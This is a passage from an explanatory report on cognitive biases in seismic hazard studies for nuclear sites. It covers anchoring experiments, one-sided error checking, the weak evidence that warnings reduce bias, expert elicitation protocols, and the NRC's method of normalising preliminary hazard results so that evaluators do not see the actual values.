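Older studies may also be wrong in a consistent direction. According to a published comment by Wang and Zhou, Bommer and Abrahamson argued in a 2006 paper that newer studies tend to give higher hazard estimates mainly because earlier ones neglected or understated ground-motion variability. If that explanation is right, evaluators who drift towards earlier estimates will tend to underestimate the hazard.

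Agreement with a neighbouring site is harder to assess. Many of the same earthquakes affect both sites, so similar results are reasonable once analysts have allowed for differences in the ground. But Bommer points out that inconsistent results would create problems for the regulator, which is a reason to want agreement whether or not the evidence supports it.

### Checking only the surprising results

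Evaluators and analysts may re-examine surprising results but let expected ones pass. The science writer Regina Nuzzo calls this "asymmetric attention", according to Scientifically Sound's *Cognitive bias impacts research reproducibility* (2016). An article from the International Association for the Study of Pain describes scientists who looked for a fault in their method when their findings were unexpected, and adds that researchers seem less likely to scrutinise results that fit their theories.

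This habit can bias a set of hazard estimates even if every correction is right. Suppose the correct ground motion for a certain annual frequency is 0.30 g. One in five calculations has an error that multiplies the answer by 1.5, giving 0.45 g, and another one in five has an error that divides it by 1.5, giving 0.20 g. The rest are correct. The geometric mean, which suits multiplicative errors, is 0.30 g because the two kinds of error cancel out.

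Now suppose the analysts consider 0.45 g suspicious, find the error every time and correct it, but let 0.20 g pass. Four-fifths of the results are now 0.30 g and one-fifth are 0.20 g, so the geometric mean is

$$0.30 \times 1.5^{-0.2} \approx 0.277 \text{ g}.$$

The analysts have cut the share of wrong answers from 40% to 20%, but they have also introduced a bias of about 8%. If they had checked a random half of the calculations, the share of wrong answers would have been the same and there would have been no bias. The direction of the bias depends on what analysts expect, so analysts who expected a high hazard would produce the opposite bias.

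The Swiss dispute partly fits this pattern. The high PEGASOS estimates drew years of hostile scrutiny, while the curve from the 1980s had remained the plants' hazard assessment even though it left out ground-motion variability.

A Spanish case shows how an error that overstates a hazard can attract attention. A study of the Concud fault, about 400 metres from the site of a planned hospital in Teruel, led the authorities to suspend the project. Bommer reports that later investigators found the fault to be much less active, mainly because a laboratory had greatly underestimated the ages of the displaced sediments. They were working on a hazard study for Spain's nuclear plants, so they might have found the error in any case. But if the laboratory had overestimated the ages, the fault would have looked less active, and there would have been no suspended hospital project to prompt a re-examination.

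The choice of observational tests can also be one-sided. Bommer is disturbed by proposals to use observations to change branch weights, and remarks that the adjustment is generally downwards. He particularly objects to using short-term records to change long-term estimates. However, he accepts using precariously balanced rocks and similar evidence to limit estimates of very strong, very rare shaking.

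### Deliberate bias, overconfidence and availability

An evaluator may deliberately choose a weight to get a particular hazard, or may drift towards that weight without noticing. NRC uses the term "motivational bias" only for deliberate attempts to affect an outcome. *Cognitive and motivational biases in decision and risk analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) uses it more broadly, for conscious or unconscious distortions caused by incentives such as self-interest and social pressure. An evaluator who drifts towards the sponsor's design spectrum and sincerely believes in the new weight might have a motivational bias in the broader sense but not in NRC's. Rules against dishonesty would do little to prevent this drift, because the evaluator is not being dishonest.

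Bommer describes an apparently deliberate case from Italy, where regional governments could move municipalities into an adjacent hazard zone at their own discretion. Just before the deadline, the region of Basilicata reclassified four municipalities. The national government had selected one of them for a nuclear waste repository, but the law banned repositories in its new zone, so the project had to stop. The officials could change the classification directly, so they did not need to adjust a logic tree.

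Overconfidence means underestimating one's uncertainty, for example by giving too narrow a range for the largest earthquake a fault can produce. Availability bias means giving too much weight to what comes easily to mind, such as a recent earthquake, a familiar model or a colleague's work. Both can occur before anyone has calculated a hazard.

Whitehead and Curtis illustrate availability bias with a 2007 experiment by Bond and colleagues. The researchers made an artificial seismic section, so they knew the correct answer, and asked 412 people to interpret it. Only 21% identified the right tectonic setting, and most kinds of specialist tended to see the structures they usually studied. The participants had none of the background information that usually comes with such data, so their error rate is a poor guide to real projects. Still, withholding hazard results would not have prevented these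 mistakes.

The biases can overlap. NRC gives the example of a newly published paper, which is easy to remember and can then become an anchor.

### Distributions that are too narrow

Anchoring can distort the range of a distribution as well as its best estimate. Suppose four evaluators in a Level 4 study would independently have built models with mean hazards of 0.7, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 in 10,000. But they all know that an earlier study gave 1.0, and each moves halfway towards it. Their results become 0.85, 1.05, 1.3 and 1.6. The average falls from 1.4 to 1.2, and the gap between the lowest and highest results halves, from 1.5 to 0.75.

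The gap would halve whatever the anchor's value. If the earlier study had given 1.4, the average would not have changed, but the four evaluators would still have appeared to agree much more closely than their evidence justified. A study can therefore understate its uncertainty even when its central estimate is unbiased.

NRC names anchoring as one reason experts' distributions tend to be too narrow. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Knol and colleagues (2010) likewise suggest that anchoring may explain part of the overconfidence researchers often observe in experts.

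Narrowing the distribution can also lower the mean hazard, even if the median stays the same. If the natural logarithm of the annual frequency has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

With a median of 1.0 in 10,000 and a $\sigma$ of 1.0, the mean is about 1.65 in 10,000. If $\sigma$ falls to 0.7, the mean falls to about 1.28, a reduction of more than a fifth.

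One-sided checking instead trims one end of the distribution. In the earlier Gutenberg–Richter example, it would remove the combination with too many earthquakes and keep the one with too few.

Bommer says that review panels on his projects have usually challenged ranges that seemed too narrow, but have sometimes questioned ranges that seemed too wide.

### When a high result precedes a sound argument

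Suppose an evaluator sees the result of 1.3 in 10,000, thinks it is high, and goes back to the ground-motion models. The evaluator finds that most of the recordings used to build model B come from softer ground than the site's, and cuts the model's weight from 0.4 to 0.2. The mean hazard falls to 0.9 in 10,000. The reason for the change is technically sound, because soft ground often amplifies shaking.

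The change could be proper, since feedback is supposed to direct attention to the inputs that matter. It could also reflect one-sided checking, in which the evaluator would never have looked for a fault in model B if the hazard had been 0.9 to begin with. Nobody can know whether the number caused the change, because nobody can observe what the same evaluator would have done after seeing a lower number.

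An evaluator's own account is weak evidence of whether bias affected a judgement. Whitehead and Curtis argue that cognitive biases are subconscious and that experts are largely unaware of them in their own judgements. They add that researchers still do not know how to observe such biases in real projects. Nuzzo's *How scientists fool themselves* (2015) reports the researcher John Ioannidis's similar view that it is impossible to document how often scientists fool themselves when they analyse data.

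Written reasons help more. Knol and colleagues recommend asking experts for them because they make biases less likely to go unrecognised. Bommer's standard for an expert judgement is "a clear line of reasoning from evidence to claim", and the evaluator's argument about soft ground might well meet it. But an argument can meet this standard even if something else led the evaluator to the weight. The old weight of 0.4 may have been defensible too, and the hazard result may have determined which of the two the evaluator chose.

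Several comparisons could make one explanation more likely than the other:

- **When the argument first appeared.** If the evaluator's notes mention soft ground before the feedback, the hazard result did not prompt the argument, though it may still have affected the size of the change. If the argument appeared only afterwards, both explanations remain open.
- **How large the change is.** Halving model B's weight raises the odds on model A from 1.5 to 4, so the new evidence should be about 2.7 times as probable under A as under B. If the team could correct model B for the softer ground, it might have no reason to reduce the weight at all.
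- **Whether model A faces the same test.** If A also relies on recordings from unsuitable ground, the argument does not favour it.
- **What an uninformed colleague would do.** Another qualified evaluator, who has not seen the hazard, could read the same argument and propose a weight. A result close to 0.4 would suggest that the number had influenced the first evaluator, although experts also disagree for other reasons.

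A pattern across many revisions could be more informative than any single revision. Suppose a team makes eight revisions after seeing a high hazard, and seven of them lower it. If each revision were independent and equally likely to raise or lower the hazard, at least seven would lower it only about 3.5% of the time. Real revisions are seldom independent, because one new dataset can affect several weights, and the preliminary hazard may have been too high for a good technical reason. The pattern would still justify a closer look at the seven reductions and at the low-hazard branches the team left alone.

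## Experiments on anchoring, warnings and feedback

Researchers cannot observe the same evaluator judging the same logic tree both with and without a hazard result. The closest substitute is to give different numbers to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. If the groups are large enough, a consistent difference between their answers must come from the numbers, whatever the participants think influenced them. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly with students answering general-knowledge questions but sometimes with professionals working in their own field.

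### The first anchoring experiments

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described adjustment from an anchor as a mental shortcut that usually works well but leads to predictable errors. The psychologist Scott Plous recounts their best-known demonstration in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. A wheel of fortune stopped at 10 for some participants and at 65 for others. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65.

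Researchers often measure the strength of the effect with an anchoring index, which divides the difference between the groups' answers by the difference between their anchors:

$$\text{index} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} \approx 0.36$$

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchor did.

A second experiment by Tversky and Kahneman is closer to a preliminary hazard calculation because the participants produced their own anchors. One group estimated the product 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another estimated the same product in ascending order. The median answers were 2,250 and 512, while the correct answer is 40,320. Plous explains that people seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. Averaging the two groups' answers would not have helped, and comparing them would have missed most of the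 error.

Between 1985 and 1987, Plous tested whether people resist anchors better on a subject they care about. He asked more than 2,000 people how likely a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Some first said whether the chance was above or below 1%, others compared it with 90% or 99%, and a third group saw no number. The low anchor produced lower estimates than no anchor, and the high anchors produced higher ones. The size of the effect did not seem to depend on how familiar people were with nuclear issues or how worried they were.

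### Professionals judging in their own field

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked dozens of estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, to value a house. The agents had twenty minutes to look around and a ten-page packet with the usual information, including recent sales nearby. The packets were identical except for the listing price. Plous gives these results for a house with an official appraisal of $135,000, which the agents did not see:

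| Listing price in the packet | Agents' mean estimate of the appraised value |
|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 |

The anchoring index between the lowest and highest listing prices is 0.49, but most of the difference comes from the lowest price. Raising the listing price from $129,900 to $149,900 added less than $2,000 to the mean estimate, an index of 0.10. Plous reports similar results for a cheaper house. Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among their three main considerations.

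Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, tested anchoring in estate agents and students. The anchoring index was 67% for the agents and 86% for the students, which suggests that expertise reduces anchoring without removing it.

#### When using the number is reasonable

The estate agents may not have been wrong to rely on the listing price. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) point out in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* that sellers do not choose listing prices at random and often base them on appraisals. The agents had no way of knowing that the experimenters had changed the price.

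How much weight a number deserves depends on its reliability. Suppose an agent's own estimate and the listing price have independent errors, with standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{own}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{list}}$. The most accurate weighted average gives the listing price a share of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{list}}^2}.$$

If the two estimates are equally reliable, the best share is one-half, so an index of 0.5 would not be a bias. In practice, sellers and agents look at many of the same nearby sales, so their errors are not independent. The best share for equally reliable estimates is still one-half, but combining them improves accuracy less than it would if the errors were independent.

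Because a calculated hazard follows from the evaluators' own inputs, it deserves no weight in their judgments unless it exposes an error or the team compares it with observations. It still seems at least as relevant as a listing price, since it comes from a serious calculation for the right site. An earlier hazard study of the same site can deserve some weight, but only for evidence that the present team lacks.

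In the online experiment in *Fooling with facts* (2019), participants made numerical predictions after receiving factual hints, which usually included the size of the same outcome in the past. Their predictions moved by roughly 60% of the size of the anchor. An earlier experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman had found an average anchoring index of 0.49, and the 2019 paper attributes its own large figure partly to the apparent relevance of the hints. It describes the facts as "overly influential", but excessive influence is harder to establish than the shift itself, because a past value is often a good guide to a future one.

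The invented evaluation team raised its hazard estimate from 1.3 to 1.7 in 10,000 when new recordings justified 2.1, which gives an index of 0.5. This is within the range found in these experiments, but they do not show that real evaluators would anchor as strongly.

#### Influence without a number

Information can also affect professionals when it contains no estimate to copy. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) describes a finding by the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror that fingerprint examiners were more likely to match a suspect's prints to those from a crime scene if they had heard that a witness placed the suspect there. The witness's account might matter to a jury, but it has no bearing on whether the ridges on two prints correspond.

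DiCiro and Sreenivasan also cite a study by Murrie and colleagues in which psychiatrists and psychologists rated offenders' case files. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had. Hazard evaluators similarly know who is paying for the study and may know which result would suit the sponsor. The forensic findings make it plausible that this knowledge influences their weights, although SSHAC evaluators, unlike someone scoring a file alone, have to defend their judgements to colleagues and a review panel.

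### How well the findings have held up

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects from earlier studies. The average effect is 0.825 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. If both groups' answers follow bell curves with the same spread, a gap of this size means a random member of the high-anchor group will give a higher answer than a random member of the low-anchor group about 72% of the time. The effect remains large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

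Effects varied widely between experiments. About 94% of this variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so the average of 0.825 is a poor forecast for an untested setting such as a hazard workshop. Effects were weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something different from the quantity in question, or when people merely happened to see it, none of which applies to hazard feedback.

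Comparing separate studies cannot easily show why an effect varies, because the studies differ in many ways at once. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tests possible causes more directly, in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants. Anchoring was stronger when anchors were more extreme and weaker when they were less informative about the answer. Distracting people with a second mental task increased anchoring. People who felt they knew more about a subject anchored less, though this result is a correlation. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, includes the same experiment, so the meta-analysis and the experiment come from one research project.

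In a study of 116 students, Wilson and colleagues found that an arbitrary number did not influence those who knew a lot about the question, presumably because they could recall an answer. This protection may not extend to hazard estimates, because even a seismologist who knows a fault very well cannot recall how often shaking at the site exceeds 0.30 g.

Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of how anchors affect the prices people would pay or accept. They found a moderate effect overall, whereas early experiments had reported strong and consistent effects.

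Researchers also disagree about why anchoring happens. In NRC's definition, as in Tversky and Kahneman's account, people start from the anchor and adjust too little. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor. But the metastudy's results fit an adjustment account better than some rival accounts. If people don't adjust from the anchor, telling them to adjust further may not help.

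#### Attachment to one's own first judgement

Evaluators who revise a preliminary model may anchor on their own earlier judgement. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) examined a similar situation in a randomised trial of academic reviewers. One group gave initial scores that tended to be lower than a control group's, and later revised them. If these reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have remained lower than the control group's.

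The experiment found no statistically significant difference between the control group's scores and the revised scores. A randomly chosen overall score from the control group had a 50.5% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen revised score, counting ties as half. With no difference between the groups, the chance would be 50%. For a second score, which rated the paper's evaluation, the chance was 48.6%.

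This is evidence that experts do not always cling to their first judgement. However, a reviewer who changes a score has much less to redo than an evaluator who has spent weeks building a source model, and a null result cannot rule out a small effect. The oil and gas interpreters who barely changed their picture of a buried reef had put more work into their first answer, but there were only six of them and no control group.

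### Whether warnings work

NRC's 2018 guidance tells study leaders that "the most effective way of countering cognitive biases" is to make experts aware of the biases and encourage them to counter these. It says studies have shown this, but cites none for the claim.

Wilson and colleagues tested warnings about anchoring by asking 408 psychology students how many physicians the local phone book listed. The students said they knew little about the question. Those in the control group saw no anchor and gave a mean estimate of 219. The others copied down a large identification number and compared it with the number of physicians. Most of them also read a warning that a number in their heads could affect their answers, and a request not to let this happen. The researchers varied what the warning said and when the students read it.

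Every group that saw the anchor gave significantly higher estimates than the control group, with or without a warning. Three groups received an accurate warning before making the comparison that a large number would push their estimates up. Their mean estimates were 487, 539 and 501, all more than twice the control group's. The groups that saw the anchor did not differ significantly from one another in pairwise tests.

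The warnings did have some effect. One group gave estimates averaging 745, then received the warning and could revise them. These students lowered their estimates significantly, but not by enough. Another group read a false warning that large numbers make people guess too low, and its estimates averaged 641. In a follow-up comparison, this mean was significantly higher than those of the three groups with correct warnings. The students appear to have adjusted their answers in whatever direction they were told, which would make a mistaken warning harmful.

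Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that to remove a bias, a person must know that it has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to correct it. A warning can supply the first two and perhaps the direction, but not the size of the effect on an individual. An evaluator who has raised model B's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and then remembers the danger of anchoring cannot tell whether the unbiased weight is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

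A prize for accuracy did not reduce anchoring either. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, the researchers offered dinner for two to whoever gave the most accurate answer. Students competing for it on the anchored question thought the anchor had influenced them less than it influenced others. In the larger experiment, students who said the anchor had no effect on them still gave a mean estimate of 365, against 219 for the control group. The warnings convinced people that others were susceptible but were much less effective at convincing them that they were susceptible too.

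#### Replications of a more hopeful result

A 2005 experiment by Epley and Gilovich suggested that warnings could work for self-generated anchors, which are numbers people think of themselves. For example, someone asked about an animal's gestation period may start from the nine months of a human pregnancy. Among 48 people at a Boston train station, a warning made people adjust further from self-generated anchors but not from numbers the experimenters supplied.

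In *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, Smith and Norris (2019) repeated the experiment with three groups of 207, 195 and 197 people. The warning slightly increased adjustment in one group, made no difference in another and decreased it in the third. Across all three groups, which together were about twelve times the size of the original sample, the warning had no overall effect.

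Later studies had similar results. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, ran three replications with 657 participants in total. Anchoring was robust, but they found no evidence that a warning changed it for either kind of anchor. Unlike the metastudy, they also found no effect of mental load, and they advise caution about claims that particular conditions strengthen or weaken anchoring. The replication record in FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists another attempt, by Kroworsch and colleagues (2021), who reported evidence against an effect of warnings on self-generated anchors.

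A preliminary hazard result has features of both kinds of anchor, since it comes from the evaluators' judgements but an analyst calculates and presents it. The replications give little reason to expect a warning to work better for one kind than for the other.

#### Other ways to reduce anchoring

Both the meta-analysis and the metastudy associate debiasing with smaller anchoring effects, which suggests that anchoring can be reduced. This does not contradict the failed replications, because "debiasing" can cover specific exercises as well as general warnings.

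One such exercise is to imagine an equally extreme anchor in the other direction, which Plous suggests may be the most effective approach. A buyer looking at an overpriced house, for instance, could consider what it would seem worth if the listing price had been surprisingly low. An evaluator who has seen a hazard of 1.3 in 10,000 could ask what weights they would defend if the result had been 0.3, and then if it had been 5. If the answers differ, the number is influencing the weights. Plous offers this as advice, though, and it relies on the evaluator to imagine a reaction that never happened.

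Forensic specialists have been more sceptical about self-correction. DiCiro and Sreenivasan argue that "self-awareness alone is insufficient" and that experts need structured external procedures, such as controlling the order in which they receive information. They describe a "bias blind spot", in which experts see others as vulnerable to bias but not themselves, and say it is a common fallacy to believe that willpower can control bias. Their article is based on existing research and does not test a remedy. They also cite a systematic review of forensic mental health assessment in which most studies documented biases but few described effective ways to reduce them.

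Research on expert elicitation does not support the NRC's confidence either. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that advice on training experts, including teaching them about common biases, has come from good practice, not formal studies. They say that, apart from some work with undergraduates, no formal study has proven that training and feedback on practice questions are effective in structured elicitation. They list "Does de-biasing work?" among the unanswered research questions.

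#### What the NRC recommends in practice

The NRC's claim that awareness is the most effective remedy is therefore too strong, at least for anchoring. It would need support from experiments in which awareness outperformed the alternatives, and the replications show little if any benefit from a warning. But the experimental warnings were short passages that students or members of the public read once. A SSHAC study can last for years, and its leaders are supposed to repeat the message and question experts whenever they offer judgements. The phrase "encourage the experts to counter them" may be meant to include this questioning.

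The guidance also describes its treatment of bias as brief and deliberately simplified, and its practical advice does not rely on awareness alone. If an expert seems overconfident, the team's leader should probe the limits of the range. If an expert prefers a familiar model, the leader should ask for technical reasons and why the alternatives are less credible. Reviewers challenge the preliminary model, and analysts withhold early hazard values from the evaluators. Where the sponsor has already chosen a reactor design, the NRC considers it very important that evaluators do not know the numerical results midway through the project.

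Concealment has the clearest logical advantage, because evaluators cannot anchor on a number they have never seen. The experiments support challenge less directly, since they mostly tested individuals working alone. A reviewer's good question can expose a weak reason, but a reviewer who has seen the same hazard result may share the evaluator's bias.

### Feedback from other experts

Experts on a SSHAC study also see one another's judgements, which can inform them or lead them to agree without good reason. Hanea and colleagues compare three established elicitation methods that differ in how they manage this exchange. All three begin with private, independent estimates so that a dominant personality cannot set the group's answer.

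- Cooke's method combines these first estimates mathematically. The experts do not see one another's answers or get a chance to revise their own.
- The IDEA protocol shows the experts the group's answers, lets them discuss the reasons, and then collects a second private estimate from each, which the analysts combine.
- SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, asks the group to agree on a single distribution after the discussion.

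Experiments with IDEA show that discussion can improve individual judgements and usually improves the group's. Experts tend to stay close to their first estimates and change them only when they hear good reasons. Hanea and colleagues call this anchoring, but the experts could also be sensibly refusing to go along with the group. The evidence for SHELF is more limited. In one recent study with three experts, the group's judgement was better than each expert's initial estimate.

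Other procedures, such as the Delphi method, collect estimates over several rounds, sometimes until the answers stop changing. Hanea and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence that any of these variations gives more reliable results. They also know of no well-powered experiment that compares the main protocols.

#### Why agreement can mislead

Convergence can make individuals more accurate while leaving the group as wrong as before. For estimates $x_i$ with an average of $\bar{x}$ and a true value $T$,

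$$(\bar{x} - T)^2 = \overline{(x_i - T)^2} - \overline{(x_i - \bar{x})^2},$$

where the bars on the right-hand side mean averages over the experts. The group's squared error is the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates.

In the earlier example, four evaluators had hazards of 0.7, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 in 10,000, an average of 1.4. If the true value is 1.0, the group's error is 0.4. Now suppose an analyst shows them the average and each moves halfway towards it, so the estimates become 1.05, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.8. The average individual squared error falls by half, from 0.475 to about 0.24, but the variance falls by the same amount, from 0.315 to about 0.08. The group's error is still 0.4, and the range of estimates no longer includes the true value.

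Exchanging reasons can work better. Suppose a colleague tells the evaluator who estimated 2.2 that their earthquake catalogue counted some events twice, and the evaluator corrects the estimate to 1.2. The average falls to 1.15 because the group has used information that only one member had. Someone who saw only the final estimates would find it hard to tell this improvement from conformity.

For this reason, the second private round in IDEA is valuable for research as well as for the estimate. Hanea and colleagues note that without this round, it is hard to know whether discussion improved individual performance. If evaluators in a Level 3 study don't write down their own weights before and after a discussion, nobody can later measure how far they converged or judge whether the reasons justified it.

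The elicitation researchers can also check accuracy by including calibration questions, whose answers are known or soon will be. No such answer is available for the shaking that a site will exceed once in 10,000 years.

### How far the results apply to hazard feedback

These experiments are only indirect evidence about hazard feedback. In most of them, people saw a number and then estimated the same kind of quantity. In the group experiments, they saw other people's answers. None of them compared the final models built by team members who had seen what their own provisional model implied with those built by members who had not.

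Evaluators choose many weights over months, with data to consult and colleagues who expect reasons, and the hazard depends on all of those weights together. These conditions could make hazard feedback less harmful than the anchoring results suggest. They could also make it more harmful, because evaluators make many small, defensible choices, and each is another chance to move towards a familiar result. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021) describes the effect of psychological biases on the choice of model structures as "a largely open question".

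A direct experiment would also have to account for large differences between teams that are unrelated to feedback. The same paper describes an exercise by Hoffman and Thiessen in which thirteen European research groups independently modelled people's exposure to radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl accident. All received the same data on fallout, diets and contaminated food. One group predicted the concentrations in people's bodies in 1989 almost perfectly. Another predicted concentrations that were too high for 1987, because it overestimated the caesium in people's diets, and too low for 1989, because it wrongly assumed that farmers would till the soil. Some of its 1989 predictions still matched the measurements, because a second error cancelled the first.

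With this much natural variation, comparing one hazard team that saw its results with one that did not would reveal little. The usual formula for comparing two groups requires about $16/d^2$ teams in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations at the 5% significance level. Even if hazard feedback had as large an effect as the average laboratory anchor, with $d$ of about 0.8, the experiment would need roughly 25 teams per group. An effect half as large would require about 100 per group. Each team counts as one observation, however many evaluators it has, because its members build one tree together.

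Testing individual specialists on a small logic tree would be cheaper. All could receive the same models and the same new recordings, but only half would see the calculated hazard before revising their weights. This experiment could measure the immediate effect of seeing a hazard value, but it could not reproduce months of work on a preliminary model or the knowledge that a real reactor depends on the answer.

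## Normalised results: showing sensitivity without the hazard value

Evaluators need sensitivity results from the first workshop onwards, but they do not yet need to know how strong the predicted shaking is. NRC therefore suggests that analysts normalise early results by dividing them by a base-case value, and withhold the actual values until Workshop 3.

### How the method works

The analyst prepares a normalised hazard plot in five steps:

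1. Choose a base case, which is one fully specified version of the hazard model.
2. Choose an annual frequency of exceedance, such as 1 in 10,000.
3. Read the ground motion at that frequency from the base-case hazard curve.
4. Divide every ground-motion value on every curve by that number.
5. Plot the results with the annual frequencies still visible.

In symbols,

$$x_k(\lambda) = \frac{a_k(\lambda)}{a_{\text{base}}(\lambda_0)},$$

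where $a_k(\lambda)$ is the ground motion that branch $k$ gives at annual frequency $\lambda$, and $\lambda_0$ is the frequency chosen in step 2. The result $x_k$ has no units.

Normalisation is meant to stop evaluators seeing which ground motion goes with which annual frequency. The NRC is concerned that this pairing could anchor evaluators and discourage them from making large changes when new data justify them. Hiding either half of the pair would be enough, but the guidance keeps the frequency visible so that evaluators can see the return period at which an important change occurs. For example, a branch that affects only the shaking expected once a century matters little to the designers of a nuclear plant.

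The base case must be well defined because a ratio is meaningless if people disagree about what 1.00 stands for. Some projects have set 1.00 as the base-case value at 1 in 10,000 a year. The analyst divides everything by the same number, so on a logarithmic axis the curves all shift sideways by the same distance and keep their shapes and relative positions.

The NRC accepts any other format that hides which annual frequency goes with which ground motion. Shares of variance qualify because they are percentages. A tornado plot of the annual frequency of exceeding 0.30 g shows both values, so the analyst would have to relabel 0.30 g as a multiple of the base value.

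### A worked example

Suppose the base case for another hypothetical site gives 0.32 g at 1 in 10,000 a year and 0.64 g at 1 in 100,000, while an alternative branch gives 0.40 g and 0.96 g. The analyst divides all four values by 0.32 g.

| Annual frequency of exceedance | Base case, actual | Alternative, actual | Base case, normalised | Alternative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.32 g | 0.40 g | 1.00 | 1.25 |
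| 1 in 100,000 | 0.64 g | 0.96 g | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The evaluators see only the frequencies and the last two columns. They learn that the alternative raises the ground motion by 25% at 1 in 10,000 and by 50% at 1 in 100,000, so the branch matters more for rarer shaking. This gives them a reason to look at inputs that control extreme shaking, such as the standard deviation of the ground-motion model or the largest earthquake a source can produce.

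They can also compare frequencies at one level of shaking. In the base case, shaking exceeds a normalised value of 2.00 once in 100,000 years. In the alternative, it does so about 2.9 times in 100,000 years, assuming the alternative curve is a straight line between its two points on logarithmic axes.

The evaluators do not learn whether the site has a high or low hazard. A site with a quarter of the shaking, with actual values of 0.08 g, 0.16 g, 0.10 g and 0.24 g, would produce the same normalised results. A reactor certified for 0.30 g would fall just short of the base-case requirement at the first site and have ample margin at the second.

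### How evaluators might recover the hidden value

Anyone who knows that the base value is 0.32 g can multiply the normalised results by it to recover the other hazard values. Evaluators often know a published figure for the site. The *Seismic Risk Assessment* for Eskom, the South African electricity utility, listed peak accelerations of 0.16 g, 0.23 g and 0.30 g for three possible nuclear sites, as baselines until a SSHAC Level 3 study was complete. When a SSHAC study began at Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington State, engineers had already used a 1996 hazard study for design and safety reviews (Coppersmith, Bommer and colleagues, 2013, *An Application of the SSHAC Level 3 Process*).

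But a published figure may differ from the base value. The 1996 Hanford study calculated shaking at the ground surface, whereas the new study calculated it at the top of a buried layer of basalt. An evaluator at the invented site who wrongly assumed a base value of 0.25 g would calculate 0.31 g and 0.75 g for the alternative branch, instead of 0.40 g and 0.96 g. The evaluator could then anchor on a hazard that the model never produced.

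Evaluators are most likely to guess the hidden hazard value correctly when the base case is a published model. Hanks and colleagues say that a study's leaders can use earlier hazard studies to build the rough model for their first sensitivity analyses. Leaders who do this would be wise to choose a base case that differs noticeably from any of those studies.

Other displays can also reveal the hazard value. Suppose a deaggregation plot shows that the shaking at 1 in 10,000 a year comes mostly from magnitude 6.5 earthquakes 20 km away, with an epsilon of about 1. A ground-motion specialist could enter these numbers into a published ground-motion model and get a fair estimate of the hidden acceleration. The plot does not explicitly pair frequency with ground motion, so it arguably meets the NRC's condition. But an analyst who wants to hide the value should leave out epsilon.

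The shape of a hazard curve contains a weaker clue, because the hazard in active and quiet regions comes from different parts of the ground-motion distribution. Of the two earlier sites, one has an earthquake every 50 years and the other every 2,000. With a typical standard deviation of 0.6 in the natural logarithm of ground motion, lowering the annual probability of exceedance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the ground motion by about 1.5 at the active site and 2.1 at the quiet one.

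This clue is of limited use because it concerns how often earthquakes occur, not how hard they shake the site, and because the evaluators know where the site is. An analyst could remove it by dividing each value by the base-case value at the same frequency. The base case would then be 1.00 everywhere and the alternative would be 1.25 and 1.50, but the ground-motion team would no longer see how quickly the shaking grows as it becomes rarer.

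### Which biases the method blocks

Normalisation works best against the tendency to adjust results towards an outside figure. An evaluator who cannot compare the model with the reactor's 0.30 g does not know whether the two differ. In the earlier reactor example, raising model A's weight from 0.60 to 0.75 brought the hazard exactly to the required level, but nobody could have chosen 0.75 for that purpose without the actual hazard values.

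Evaluators can still see which branches raise the hazard. An evaluator who assumes the sponsor would always prefer a lower result could give those branches less weight without knowing the base value. Normalisation prevents evaluators from aiming at a particular number, but not from pushing the result up or down. Shares of variance would hide the direction too, since they show how much a fork matters but not which branch is higher. But ground-motion specialists often already know which model predicts stronger shaking.

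#### The base case as an anchor

The method also stops evaluators anchoring on an early hazard value in g, but they can anchor instead on the base case's normalised value of 1.00. That value looks normal and 1.25 looks like a departure, although the analyst may have built the base case before anyone had evaluated the data. If new recordings justified a final model at 1.50, a team uncomfortable with being so far from 1.00 might stop at 1.25.

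The analyst could weaken this effect by showing the same results with a different base. If the alternative branch becomes the base case, its values are 1.00 and 2.40, and those of the original base case are 0.80 and 1.60. The comparison is the same, but the original base case now looks low. No experiment has tested whether this helps hazard evaluators, though it resembles the exercise of imagining an anchor in the opposite direction.

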